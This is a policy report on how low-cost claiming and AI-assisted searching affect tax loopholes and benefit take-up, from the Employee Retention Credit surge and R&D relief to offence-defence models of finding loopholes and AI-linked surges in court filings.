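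Promoters advertised the credit, often on social media, and charged up to 25% of the refund. By March 2022, the number of claims the IRS flagged for possible examination had risen more than a hundredfold. The IRS loosened its checks to process claims faster. The Treasury's inspector general for tax later estimated that the looser checks led to $2 billion in mistaken payments and advised the IRS to consider reviewing nearly 185,000 claims worth almost $42 billion, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA says IRS should review $42 billion in ERC claims*.

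On July 26, 2023, the IRS announced that it had cleared its backlog. Seven weeks later it had more than 600,000 open claims, almost all filed since the start of July, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. On September 14 the IRS stopped processing new claims. The IRS (2023) said it had received about 3.6 million claims by then and was raising its target time for processing claims already filed from 90 days to 180.

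It missed even that target. The number of waiting claims stayed at about 792,000 from October 2023 to April 2024, and an IRS official told GAO that staff processed only hardship cases during that time. The IRS also invited employers to withdraw unpaid claims, and by January 2025 employers had asked to withdraw $829 million worth. Employers that had already received money they weren't entitled to could return it at a discount of 15% or 20%, which brought in nearly $1 billion.

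The IRS also used the pause to build a computer model that sorted more than a million amended returns by risk. In June 2024 it announced that 10% to 20% of the claims it had reviewed were in the highest-risk group, another 60% to 70% carried an "unacceptable" risk, and 10% to 20% looked low-risk. The IRS refused the riskiest claims, paid the safest and put the rest through more tests. That August it said it had sent 28,000 refusals, which it expected to prevent up to $5 billion in improper payments. The backlog kept growing. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, put it at about 1.2 million claims in late October 2024.

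In July 2025 Congress cancelled all unpaid claims for the second half of 2021 that employers had filed after January 31, 2024. It also gave the IRS more time to recover some wrongly paid credits and introduced penalties for promoters who didn't check that their clients qualified. The Joint Committee on Taxation expected the changes to save $1.6 billion by 2028, less than 1% of what the credit had cost.

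The IRS says that by the end of 2025 it had closed all but about 41,000 claims, which were in examination or appeal. Most of the remaining disputes are about refusals. An employer has two years to sue after a refusal, and an appeal within the IRS doesn't extend that deadline, so in April the IRS (2026) introduced a simpler way to ask for more time. For employers refused in the summer of 2024, the deadline had passed by late 2026 unless they had obtained an extension. Lundstedt (2026) writes in *Tri-State, First Source and the ERC refund clock* that recent court cases are also changing how employers contest refusals. Some refunds were still outstanding in June, when the payroll company Vensure Employer Solutions took credit for an IRS change that it said would release long-delayed refunds to 230,000 businesses (*Vensure Advocacy Leads to IRS Change Unlocking Long-Delayed ERC Refunds*, 2026).

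### What became cheap?

Promoters made it easier for employers to learn about the credit, claim it and argue that they qualified. Their advertisements also helped some employers who had valid claims and would otherwise never have made them. Promoters prepared the amended returns and, if an employer didn't obviously qualify, could supply an argument that it did. A popular argument was that government orders elsewhere had disrupted the employer's suppliers and so partly suspended its own business. The IRS said that businesses with supply problems would very rarely qualify on that basis.

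Claiming also seemed to carry little risk. Suppose an employer with 20 staff claimed the maximum of $520,000 through a promoter who took 25%, but only if the IRS paid. The employer would keep $390,000 if the claim succeeded, so even a 1% chance of payment was worth $3,900. Until July 2025, the IRS's usual 20% penalty for excessive refund claims did not cover employment taxes. If the IRS spotted a bad claim before paying, it would probably just refuse it. In the earlier cost model, C, D and L were all close to zero for the employer, so nearly any chance of success made a claim worthwhile.

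The employer's risk was larger once the IRS had paid the claim. If the employer later had to return the whole $520,000, it would lose the $130,000 fee unless the promoter refunded it, and it might also owe interest and penalties. Professional duties offered little protection, because many promoters weren't licensed tax advisers.

The surge in the summer of 2023 is the best evidence that marketing mattered. Congress hadn't changed the credit since November 2021, and most employers could claim it only for wages paid before October of that year. Yet about 600,000 claims arrived in less than three months. The approaching deadline for 2020 claims may have contributed, but it was seven months away when the IRS stopped processing.

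Promoters sold the three services together, so it is harder to tell which one made the difference. The IRS could find out more from its own files. By 2023 it was using a questionnaire to ask employers under examination how they had qualified. If the supply-chain argument became common only after promoters started advertising it, the argument probably brought in employers who would not otherwise have claimed the credit. If most employers instead relied on a fall in sales, they needed only to hear about the credit and get help with the form.

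### How many of the claims used a loophole?

Some claims were evasion. An IRS project to find invented businesses claiming pandemic credits stopped hundreds of millions of dollars in payments. By February 2025 the IRS had opened 545 criminal investigations into claims worth more than $5.6 billion, and 38 of those investigations had led to convictions.

Other claims were at least arguable. A restaurant that had to close its dining room but could still sell takeaway meals had a good case that an order had partly suspended its business. A factory waiting for parts from a closed supplier had a weaker one. IRS lawyers told GAO that the test was subjective. Sheppard (2024), a tax lawyer, describes the IRS's position on government orders as an effort to limit access to the credit. Promoters exploited a loophole when they used the vagueness of "partly suspended" to bring in businesses that the pandemic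 had barely touched.

An employer could also meet the sales test if its sales fell for reasons unrelated to COVID-19, as IRS guidance confirmed. For example, a café that lost half its customers to a new rival next door could qualify. Congress may have deliberately left out a requirement that the pandemic cause the fall in sales, to keep the rule simple in an emergency.

Nobody knows how many claims fell into each group. Tax professionals told the IRS in 2023 that in some cases at least 95% of recent claims were ineligible, but this was anecdotal and covered only a few months. The IRS had refused, reversed or recovered about 214,000 claims by April 2025, roughly 4% of the nearly 5 million it had processed by that June. The true share of bad claims must be higher, because the IRS examined so few. For example, it flagged 96,653 employers that might have used the same wages for both the credit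 and a forgiven loan, but selected 652 for examination. GAO recommended that the IRS estimate how much it had paid out improperly, but the IRS declined, saying the estimate would cost more than it was worth.

The Employee Retention Credit is more useful as evidence of what happens once thousands of people use the same weak argument and the IRS lacks the time to reject it. It is poor evidence that loopholes are hard to find, because the eligibility rules were public and the most popular dubious argument took little legal skill to invent.

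### How do claims overwhelm a tax authority?

Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 honest claims a month for $50,000 each, and its examiners have time to check 100 of them. A false claim has about a 10% chance of being caught. If getting caught costs $500,000 in penalties, legal bills and lost business, the filer of a false claim loses $5,000 on average.

Now promoters mislead 9,000 more businesses a month into filing false claims. The examiners can still check only 100, so the chance of being caught falls to 1%, and a false claim earns the filer $44,500 on average. This gives people who understand the odds a reason to join in, which lowers the chance of being caught further. To deter them again without hiring more examiners, the office would have to raise the cost of getting caught to almost $5 million.

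The office has three obvious ways to respond:

- It can keep paying the claims it hasn't checked. It will then pay 8,910 false claims a month, at a cost of about $446 million.
- It can pay nothing until it has checked everything. One month's claims will take 100 months to check, so even the honest businesses in that first month will wait more than four years on average.
- It can let a computer model decide. If the model rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of honest ones, the office will pay 900 false claims a month and turn away 100 honest businesses. If those 100 appeal, and each appeal takes as long as a check, the examiners will have no time for anything else.

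The IRS loosened its checks on Employee Retention Credit claims in 2022, stopped processing them in 2023 and began sorting them with a risk model in 2024. Its average processing time rose from 71 days in 2022 to 546 days in early 2025.

Honest employers suffer most from a delay like this, because they may have been counting on the money, while an employer that wasn't entitled to a refund loses nothing by waiting. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reported that eligible businesses needed the refunds to pay their expenses, that some refusal letters left out critical information, and that businesses whose refund cheques were stolen waited months for new ones. It ranked slow refunds and confusing refusals on amended returns first in its *Most Serious Problems* list for 2025.

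A tax authority could hire more examiners, but the IRS is shrinking. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that the agency expected to have about 25% fewer staff in the 2026 financial year and planned to rely more on AI. AI could help a lot with the slow work of reading forms, which badly delayed the IRS, but it would help less with finding out whether a county order had closed a particular shop in 2021.

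Legal exploits might be easier to handle in this respect than false claims, which have to be checked one at a time because each depends on different facts. If 10,000 companies use the same legal argument, a single court ruling can defeat them all. The overload would be worse if AI gave each company a different argument. Schneier describes this danger, but the credit is not a test of it because promoters mostly reused a few arguments.

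### Research tax relief in Britain

Britain had a similar problem with tax relief for small companies' research and development. Advisers marketed the relief for a share of the money, and the main test was vague. The work had to seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty, which a tax official couldn't judge from a few numbers on a return.

Unlike the IRS, the British tax authority, HMRC, examined a random sample of research relief claims to measure error and fraud. It estimated that they made up 24.4% of the cost of the small-company scheme in 2020–21 and 16.7% of the cost of all research relief. The overall figure amounted to £1.13 billion, more than three times HMRC's earlier estimate for the same year. These estimates include claims that advisers hadn't marketed, so they don't isolate the effect of marketing.

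From August 2023, HMRC required companies to submit a form describing their projects and naming any adviser who had helped with the claim. The number of claims fell by about a quarter in 2023–24. The government had also made the relief less generous that April, so the fall can't be due to the form alone. But the form did make each claim more work for the company and easier for HMRC to check. The IRS considered a similar form in 2023 but dropped it, partly because staff would have had to deal with the replies.

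## What happens to entitlements when claiming costs almost nothing?

Many people never claim money that the law entitles them to, so some programmes cost much less than they would if everyone applied. People who claim this money aren't exploiting a loophole, unlike the promoters who stretched the rules of the Employee Retention Credit. But a programme's budget may still depend on some people not claiming, and AI could make claiming almost effortless. Courts and complaints bodies already receive far more cases than they did before chatbots, though AI is probably only part of the reason. There is little evidence yet about benefit claims.

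### How many people don't claim?

Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit, credit or remedy who actually claim it. It varies a lot between programmes:

| Programme | Period | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| US food assistance (SNAP) | 2022 financial year | 88% |
| US Earned Income Tax Credit | 2022 tax year | 78% |
| UK Pension Credit | Year ending March 2024 | 62% |
| US company refunds for losses | Before the 2017 tax act | 37% |

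The Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the wages of low-paid workers. Its official national participation rate is 78%, but the IRS's *EITC participation rates by state* also gives an estimate of 80.8% from a different survey. Estimates from that survey stayed between 76% and 81% from 2014 to 2022, even though tax software can work out the credit for anyone who files a return. Food assistance reached a larger share of eligible people, 88% in 2022, which was a record for the programme according to USDA's *Reaching Those in Need*.

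Pension Credit supplements the incomes of poor British pensioners. Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025) reports that take-up fell from 65% to 62% in a year, despite a government awareness campaign. The families who missed out lost an average of about £2,600 a year, according to IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out*. The government says it can't currently estimate take-up of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. *Missing Out 2025* (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025) estimates that Britons would leave £24.1 billion unclaimed in 2025/26, including discounts on household bills.

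Companies leave money unclaimed too. In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, Zwick (2021) studied American companies that had made a loss and could use it to reclaim tax paid in earlier, profitable years. In 1.2 million observations from corporate tax returns, only 37% of eligible companies claimed the refund. The others could usually set the loss against future profits, but a struggling company might never have any. Small companies were more likely to claim if they had a sophisticated tax preparer. To check whether this was just because companies that wanted the refund chose better preparers, Zwick looked at cases where a preparer died or moved away. Congress has since ended these refunds for most losses, but an AI system could give small companies the same kind of help with other claims.

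### Can a tedious form be useful?

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) argued that a government might want to make a benefit unpleasant to claim. Economists call such an obstacle an ordeal. It can help when officials can't see who is in need, because the people who need the benefit most will put up with the most trouble to get it.

Suppose a charity gives a $50 food parcel to anyone who queues for two hours. Someone who could earn $10 an hour gives up $20 to queue and gains $30 overall. Someone who could earn $40 an hour would give up $80, so they don't queue. The charity therefore reaches the poorer person without checking anyone's income, but the queue wastes two hours of that person's time.

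A complicated form might have the opposite effect and deter the lower earner. If the higher earner can fill it in in 20 minutes, that time costs them about $13. If the lower earner reads badly and needs six hours, the time costs them $60, so only the higher earner applies. Whether friction helps the neediest therefore depends on whom it burdens most.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested whether information and help with applying would raise enrollment among about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it. They randomly sent some people a letter saying that they probably qualified, sent others the letter with an offer of help applying, and sent the rest nothing. Over the next nine months, 6% of those sent nothing enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent only the letter and 18% of those also offered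 help.

The extra enrollees had higher incomes and better health. Average benefits were about 20% lower among enrollees in the letter group, and about 30% lower in the group offered help, than among enrollees who got neither. If the people who would have enrolled anyway received the same average benefit as that last group, the extra enrollees in both groups received about 55% as much. Friction had mostly kept out people with less to gain, as Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted.

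In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of local US Social Security offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The closures therefore discouraged many people who would have qualified, especially those with little education.

### Is it enough to tell people?

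For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the IRS to send new letters to 35,050 people who had filed a tax return but hadn't claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. The IRS had already written to them once. Their unclaimed credits totaled $26 million, or about $740 each.

A second letter much like the first led about 14% to claim. A simpler letter raised this to 23%, and one that also showed how much money was available raised it to 31%. Reassurances about stigma or the risk of an audit made no clear difference. Many people apparently failed to claim because they didn't understand the first letter, a problem an AI assistant could easily solve.

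But these people had already done most of the work by filing a return, and only had to complete a short worksheet. Linos and colleagues (2022) later ran six experiments in California, with about a million observations, that sent messages aimed at people who might not have filed at all. None of the messages had a detectable effect on filing or claiming. An AI agent that prepared the whole return might increase both, provided that people without tax software or an accountant were willing to use it.

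### What would full take-up cost?

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year and 60% of eligible people claim. If everyone claimed and the average award stayed the same, the programme would cost about $16.7 billion ($10 billion ÷ 0.6). If the new claimants received 55% as much as existing ones, as in Pennsylvania, it would cost about $13.7 billion.

People who claim only once it becomes easy may receive smaller awards, because someone owed $3,000 has more reason to struggle through a form than someone owed $100. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, found that the programme reached nearly all eligible households below the poverty line but only about half of those above it. Benefits shrink as income rises, so the households it missed would generally receive less. In a disability programme, the new claimants could instead be owed more if the people who found the form hardest were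 also the most severely ill.

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) shows roughly how much money is involved. The Tax Policy Center's *Do all people eligible for the EITC participate?* reports that, in older data, about 80% of eligible people claimed the credit and received about 85% of the money available. The IRS reports that about 23 million workers and families had received roughly $64 billion by December 2024. If that was also 85% of the possible total, payments would rise by about $11 billion a year if everyone eligible claimed. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the $64 billion went to people who didn't qualify.

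New benefit claims can easily upset a budget, as Britain found in 2024. In July the government limited winter fuel payments, worth up to £300, to pensioners who received Pension Credit or another means-tested benefit. Claims for Pension Credit then jumped, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Up to 760,000 families were missing out on pension credit last year*. Each successful new claim for £2,600, the average unclaimed amount, would cancel the savings from more than eight pensioners who had lost £300.

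### Has AI increased the number of claims?

A columnist for Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could research and submit an appeal against a British home's council tax band with one click, for about 12p. The take-up figures are too old to show whether people are using AI this way to claim benefits. The best evidence so far comes from American federal courts.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) counted civil lawsuits filed by people without a lawyer, excluding prisoners' petitions. They filed an average of 4,152 a quarter between late 2007 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and 6,423 a quarter from then until September 2025, a rise of 55%. Suits filed by people with lawyers fell by 3%.

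The new cases also create more work. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted docket entries, which record each motion, response and order in a case. By mid-2025, a court's self-represented cases together were producing 158% more entries in their first 180 days than before AI. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a plaintiff mainly has to tell a clear story, and was essentially absent from patent and securities fraud cases.

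Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and suggests that household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law pushed more people into court. Cohen-Sasson's data make this less convincing as a full explanation, because the self-represented share of cases grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year after it. Weaker enforcement could still explain part of the especially large jump in 2025.

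AI-written text accounts for only part of the increase. The extra lawsuits make up about 35% of the new quarterly total. In two large categories of case, Cohen-Sasson found signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of complaints that people wrote without a court form, after adjusting for false alarms. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of a sample of complaints in early 2026. Some plaintiffs may have asked a chatbot whether to sue and then written the complaint themselves, which a detector could not identify. Georgetown Law also doubts that Shah and Levy's detector is reliable on legal documents.

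Easier access to court doesn't seem to help people win. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints had no better win rate. The people who used AI may have had weaker cases to begin with, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI harmed them.

Other countries report similar surges. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 examples from 11 countries, including information requests in Australia and comments on local planning in Britain. In 58 of them, government officials said AI was involved. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed most of the rise to AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

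Schmitz and colleagues searched for surges that people had blamed on AI, so their collection can't show how common these surges are. Only 25 of the 84 examples have yearly counts, and some of those counts began rising before ChatGPT was released.

Complaints bodies also have difficulty separating causes. Britain's Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, but *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) mentions housing reform and greater awareness of consumers' rights as well as AI. Ireland's data protection regulator blamed AI for a surge in complaints and asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

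### Is this the law working or failing?

One view is that when claiming takes almost no effort, people finally receive what the law promised them. If a statute gives a credit to every eligible worker but only 60% claim it, the programme is failing the other 40%, who were never told that the government was counting on them not to apply.

The other view is that the legislature chose the size of the award knowing roughly how many people would claim it. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's benefits department explicitly bases its budgets on past take-up. If lawmakers had expected everyone to claim, they might have offered less. On this view, they intended the $10 billion programme to cost $10 billion, and full take-up exceeds that amount.

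The first view is more faithful to the law, because a budget forecast isn't a condition of eligibility. But the second is right that somebody has to pay. If the budget stays at $10 billion and everyone claims the same average amount, each award would fall by 40%. Even with the smaller awards for late claimants, the cut would be about 27%. In a programme like SNAP, which already reaches most of the poorest households, those households would lose money to people who are better off.

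Long queues can form even when there is enough money to pay the claims. Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 appeals a month and normally receives 900. If appeals rise by 55%, as in the German courts, it will receive 1,395 and fall behind by 395 a month. After a year, 4,740 appeals will be waiting, and a new one will wait almost five months for its turn.

Entitlements are also more exposed to easier claiming than tax rules are to easier search. Courts, advisers and conscience can all stop a tax exploit, but none of them would stop a pensioner from claiming Pension Credit they are legally entitled to. If the difficulty of claiming disappears, the only remaining limits are the eligibility rules and people's reluctance to accept help.

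### What can governments do?

Automatic payment removes the need to claim. Scotland pays its Winter Heating Payment automatically to people who already receive certain low-income benefits, according to the Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025). This works well when the government already holds the facts that decide eligibility. It shortens the queue but makes the budget problem worse, because everyone eligible gets paid.

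Fees quickly reduce the number of claims, but they don't reliably discourage weak ones. In 2013 Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 to bring a case to an employment tribunal, and the number of cases fell by about two-thirds. The share of cases that succeeded also fell slightly, which suggests that the fees didn't mainly deter people with bad cases. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they stopped people from getting justice. Fees don't always prevent a surge in claims either. American federal courts charge $405 to file a lawsuit, but they can waive the fee for people who can't afford it. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests, but many countries forbid charging people to apply for welfare.

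A cap on the number of requests per person is gentler on people who need to make only one. It requires a reliable way to identify people, because otherwise they can apply under several names. It also does nothing about a single complaint that runs to thousands of pages, for which a word limit would make more sense.

Legislatures can also tighten eligibility or reduce awards. Of these responses, only this one directly fixes an overspent benefits budget, and honest claimants cannot use better AI to get around it. It also takes money from people who were claiming all along.

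Making the form harder will probably stop working as a way to screen claimants. An ordeal screens people only if it takes them some effort, and an AI agent can fill in a 40-page form as easily as a short one. Governments that still want an ordeal would have to require something an agent can't do, such as visiting an office. Such visits would be hardest on people who are ill, disabled or live far away, much like the office closures that Deshpande and Li studied.

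Governments responded explicitly in just over half of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures such as guidance or an AI tool for one step of the process. Governments can introduce a fee or close an online form much faster than they can connect the databases needed for automatic payment. A government that waits until it can no longer manage the queue of claims may therefore have little choice but to make claiming harder again.

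## Who gains more when avoiders and lawmakers can both search cheaply?

Making loopholes easier to find probably helps avoiders first, because a government that finds one still has to close it. Lawmakers could gain more in the long run, but only if they repair laws much faster or catch most exploits before a bill passes. In 2026 legislatures were using AI mainly to write laws, not to look for loopholes in them.

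### When does more searching help the defender?

In military studies, the offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine how it changes when both sides invest more. Their model of undiscovered software flaws also applies to loopholes.

Suppose a statute contains N loopholes. Avoiders find A of them at random, and the government finds D. If the government closes every loophole it finds, the number that avoiders can still use is, on average,

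A × (N − D) / N

In a statute with 100 loopholes, avoiders have 9 usable ones if each side finds 10, and 25 if each side finds 50. If each side finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. More searching helps avoiders at first because the two sides rarely find the same loopholes. Later it helps the government, which by then has found nearly all the loopholes.

The model assumes that one side's discoveries don't predict the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. The same could happen in tax law if authorities and advisers used similar AI models.

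Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology often shifts the balance between offense and defense. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure that balance. Tax revenue would be a poor measure for similar reasons, since it could stay steady while avoiders and lawmakers both spent far more on the contest.

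### Do statutes meet the conditions?

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- At some level of effort, the attacker finds openings that the defender has missed.
- One opening is enough to do real damage, and there is almost no damage if the defender has covered them all.
- With enough effort, the defender can cover every opening.
- An opening is nearly useless to the attacker once the defender has covered it.

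Statutes easily meet the first two. Whether they meet the third depends on how many exploits there are, and on whether lawmakers can find them faster than new laws create new ones.

The fourth is the biggest problem, because a tax official who finds a loophole has to persuade a legislature or a court to close it. If the government closes only a share r of the loopholes it finds, the formula for what avoiders can use becomes A × (1 − rD/N). The table applies this to the statute with 100 loopholes.

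| Loopholes each side finds | Usable if the government closes all it finds | Usable if it closes 80% | Usable if it closes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 43 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 66 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

If the government closes half or fewer of the loopholes it finds, every increase in searching helps avoiders. Congress left known errors in the 2017 tax act in place for years, which suggests that the government could easily close that few.

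### How many exploits are open at once?

A second model includes time. In the long run, the number of open exploits equals the number people discover each year multiplied by the number of years each one stays open. If people discover 10 a year and each stays open for three years, 30 are open at any time.

If AI raises discoveries to 200 a year, open exploits rise to 600. To get back to 30, the government would have to close each one within about 55 days. Congress's fastest repair to the 2017 act took three months, and even the urgent PHP patches took 71 days. Alternatively, lawmakers could screen bills before passing them. If screening removed 90% of the exploits, 20 a year would get through and 60 would be open. Closing each of those within 18 months would reduce the total to 30.

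The model leaves out the value of each exploit, so the $9 billion black liquor credit counts the same as an exploit worth $5,000. It also leaves out whether anyone dares to use an exploit, and it assumes that repair time doesn't depend on the number of exploits. If Congress could repair only 50 a year and 200 were discovered, the backlog would grow by 150 every year without levelling off.

The figure of 60 also excludes exploits in laws already in force. If half of the 200 discoveries came from those laws, screening out 90% of the rest would leave 110 a year, or 330 open exploits.

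### Why are repairs slow?

Congress passed the 2017 tax act through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most corrections needed 60 votes, so Republicans had to win over Democrats, all of whom had voted against the act. A loophole left open also creates a group of people who would lose money if Congress closed it.

The IRS can act faster by issuing a notice that makes people report a suspicious transaction. But in 2021 the Supreme Court let an adviser challenge such a notice in court without first breaking the rule and paying a penalty. *The Trouble with Targeting Tax Shelters* (Blank and Glogower, 2022) describes the ruling as a potential new obstacle to the disclosure rules. The adviser had argued that the IRS skipped the required public comment. Replacing that notice with a regulation later took the IRS from April 2023 to January 2025.

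Lawmakers can make up for some of the delay by backdating a repair. In 1986 Congress gave estates a deduction for selling shares to a company's employee share plan, but it forgot to require that the deceased had owned the shares. One executor bought $11.2 million of shares, sold them to a plan two days later at a small loss, and saved the estate about $2.5 million in tax. Congress closed the loophole a year later and backdated the change. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court allowed this, partly because Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little over a year. The Court might not uphold a change that reached back ten years, and the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

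### Could software screen a law before it passes?

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would read a draft bill, regulation, ruling or court opinion and look for ways to combine it with existing law to save tax. The drafters could then change the wording. Judges sometimes attempt this kind of search by hand. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court checked that its decision wouldn't enable an exotic tax shelter, but its analysis took only two paragraphs.

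Checking a new law for exploits takes much less work than checking all the existing ones. Suppose there are 100,000 existing statutes, regulations, rulings and cases, and each exploit combines two such sources. A new law adds 100,000 pairs to check, compared with about 5 billion pairs among the existing sources. Blair-Stanek and colleagues expected private tax advisers to be able to afford the larger search more easily than the IRS or academic researchers.

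One of their examples starts with a 1974 IRS ruling that a company that swaps its own shares for another company's shares has a tax cost of zero in the shares it receives. This normally hurts taxpayers, because a lower cost means a larger taxable gain later. But a separate provision taxed American companies when their foreign subsidiaries bought certain American property, and the taxable amount was based on the property's tax cost.

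The accounting firm PwC found a way to combine the two. A foreign subsidiary could put $100 million in cash, along with some of its own shares, into a new American company in return for that company's shares. On PwC's reading, those shares had a tax cost of zero, so the group could bring home the $100 million without paying tax. The IRS revoked the 1974 ruling in 2006. A check when the ruling was issued might have caught the combination.

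Courts can't always make up for lawmakers' failure to check a new law against existing ones. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a plan in which business owners' tax-free retirement accounts owned companies that qualified for an export tax break. Congress had created the accounts in 1997, more than two decades after the tax break, and the court noted that Congress had enacted both. A sentence in the 1997 law barring the accounts from owning such companies would have prevented the plan.

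Lawyers would still have to review whatever the software found. Blair-Stanek and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed exploits because they think people are good at judging whether a strategy is plausible. If the software flagged 500 strategies and each took three hours to assess, 20 lawyers working ten-hour days would need seven and a half days. The 2017 act took 50 days from introduction to signature, so there would be time for the review, but Congress would have to repeat part of it after every late change to the bill.

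Under the proposal, the government would also require people to report tax strategies that they or their advisers found with AI, unless the AI tool was publicly available. The main concern was that a big accounting firm would secretly build such a tool. Anyone could buy access to the models that produced strategies in the team's 2025 tests, so the exception would now cover a lot of the searching.

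Shelter Check was still a work in progress when Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* described it in 2023. In its 2025 tests, the team didn't try to check a bill against the whole tax code.

### What happens when schemes and audits adapt to each other?

A government that can't close a loophole can still try to catch the people who use it. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) simulates a contest between tax schemes and audit rules. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best-scoring solutions, combines them and makes random changes.

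One group of solutions consisted of 100 sequences of transactions. The other consisted of 100 audit score sheets, each of which divided a fixed number of points among suspicious kinds of transaction. A scheme's score was

L × (1 − s)

where L is the loss the taxpayer could deduct and s is the audit score, which represents the chance of an audit. The score sheets earned more when the schemes earned less.

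The simulation centred on iBOB, a known tax scheme. Mr Jones controls a partnership that owns a hotel worth $200, and he would have a taxable gain of $79 if it sold the hotel. A family trust that he also controls buys most of the partnership with a promissory note it never intends to pay. A tax election then lets the trust raise its tax cost in the hotel to the current value, so selling the hotel produces no taxable gain.

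The outcome depended on what the auditors could detect:

- When nothing on the score sheets could detect iBOB, the scheme emerged in 34% of runs and spread once it appeared.
- When the score sheets could detect every profitable scheme, the auditors won from the start.
- When every score sheet had to ignore one kind of transaction, to represent a limited budget, neither side won for long. A scheme that used the blind spot spread quickly, the auditors slowly shifted their attention, and another scheme took over.

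Hemberg and colleagues designed the third experiment to produce these swings, and they knew which scheme they were looking for. The simulation also reduced partnership tax to a few rules. iBOB relies on a promissory note that nobody intends to pay, which makes it closer to evasion than to a clever reading of the law.

Bhattacharya (2025), in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, repeated the contest with one language model as the tax planner and another as the auditor. The planner found more effective versions of iBOB than those already known, and the advantage again shifted back and forth between them. In both studies the auditors could respond as soon as they had a better rule, whereas a real tax authority would also need staff to carry out the audits.

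### What advantages does each side have?

Lawmakers choose the wording of the law and can test it before anyone else sees it. They can also ban an activity for anyone without a licence, which leaves less room for creative readings. Broad standards, such as general anti-avoidance rules, can defeat exploits that nobody predicted.

Private testing works better for an agency that writes its own regulations than for Congress, which often rewrites bills during public negotiations. But the public can help search for loopholes, as the law professors did with the 2017 act.

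Avoiders search after the wording is fixed, so a bill that passes a check by a 2027 model may have to withstand searches by 2035 models. Avoiders also know their own business better than the government does, and they can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Lawmakers have to find every exploit, because an avoider needs only one that works.

American limits on chip exports show that this can happen even when an agency moves fairly quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and data-transfer speed. The chipmaker Nvidia slowed the data transfer on one chip and sold it as the A800. A year after the first restrictions, the department dropped the data-transfer test, which brought the A800 under the rules, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that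 it needed a licence for the H20 too. The department can issue these rules without waiting for public comment, yet each repair still took at least a year.

The same tools can help both lawmakers and avoiders. Fratrič and colleagues built their loophole finder to help policymakers, but they also ask whether AI can make tax planning available to everyone.

### What do governments do with AI now?

In a survey, 44% of American state legislative staff had used AI for work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024 (The Economist, 2026). Each congressional office largely decides for itself how to use AI, and House rules don't forbid AI-written legislative material (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November, European Parliament President Metsola said that AI could help draft amendments but that members must remain responsible for their decisions (Kitson, 2026).

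So far AI seems to have made careful drafting harder. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) cites a Politico report that lawyers in the House drafting office spend longer fixing AI-written bills than writing them from scratch would take. AI drafts can cite the wrong statute or confuse a tax credit with a deduction. A bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states can exclude Washington, DC, from a programme. Such mistakes could become loopholes if the lawyers miss them.

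The office has 78 attorneys, and their average experience has fallen by 22% since the 2019–20 Congress. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the AI drafts as part of a much longer decline in congressional capacity. Requests rose by only 5.7% over the first 13 months of the current Congress, so the extra work on each bill may matter more than the number of bills.

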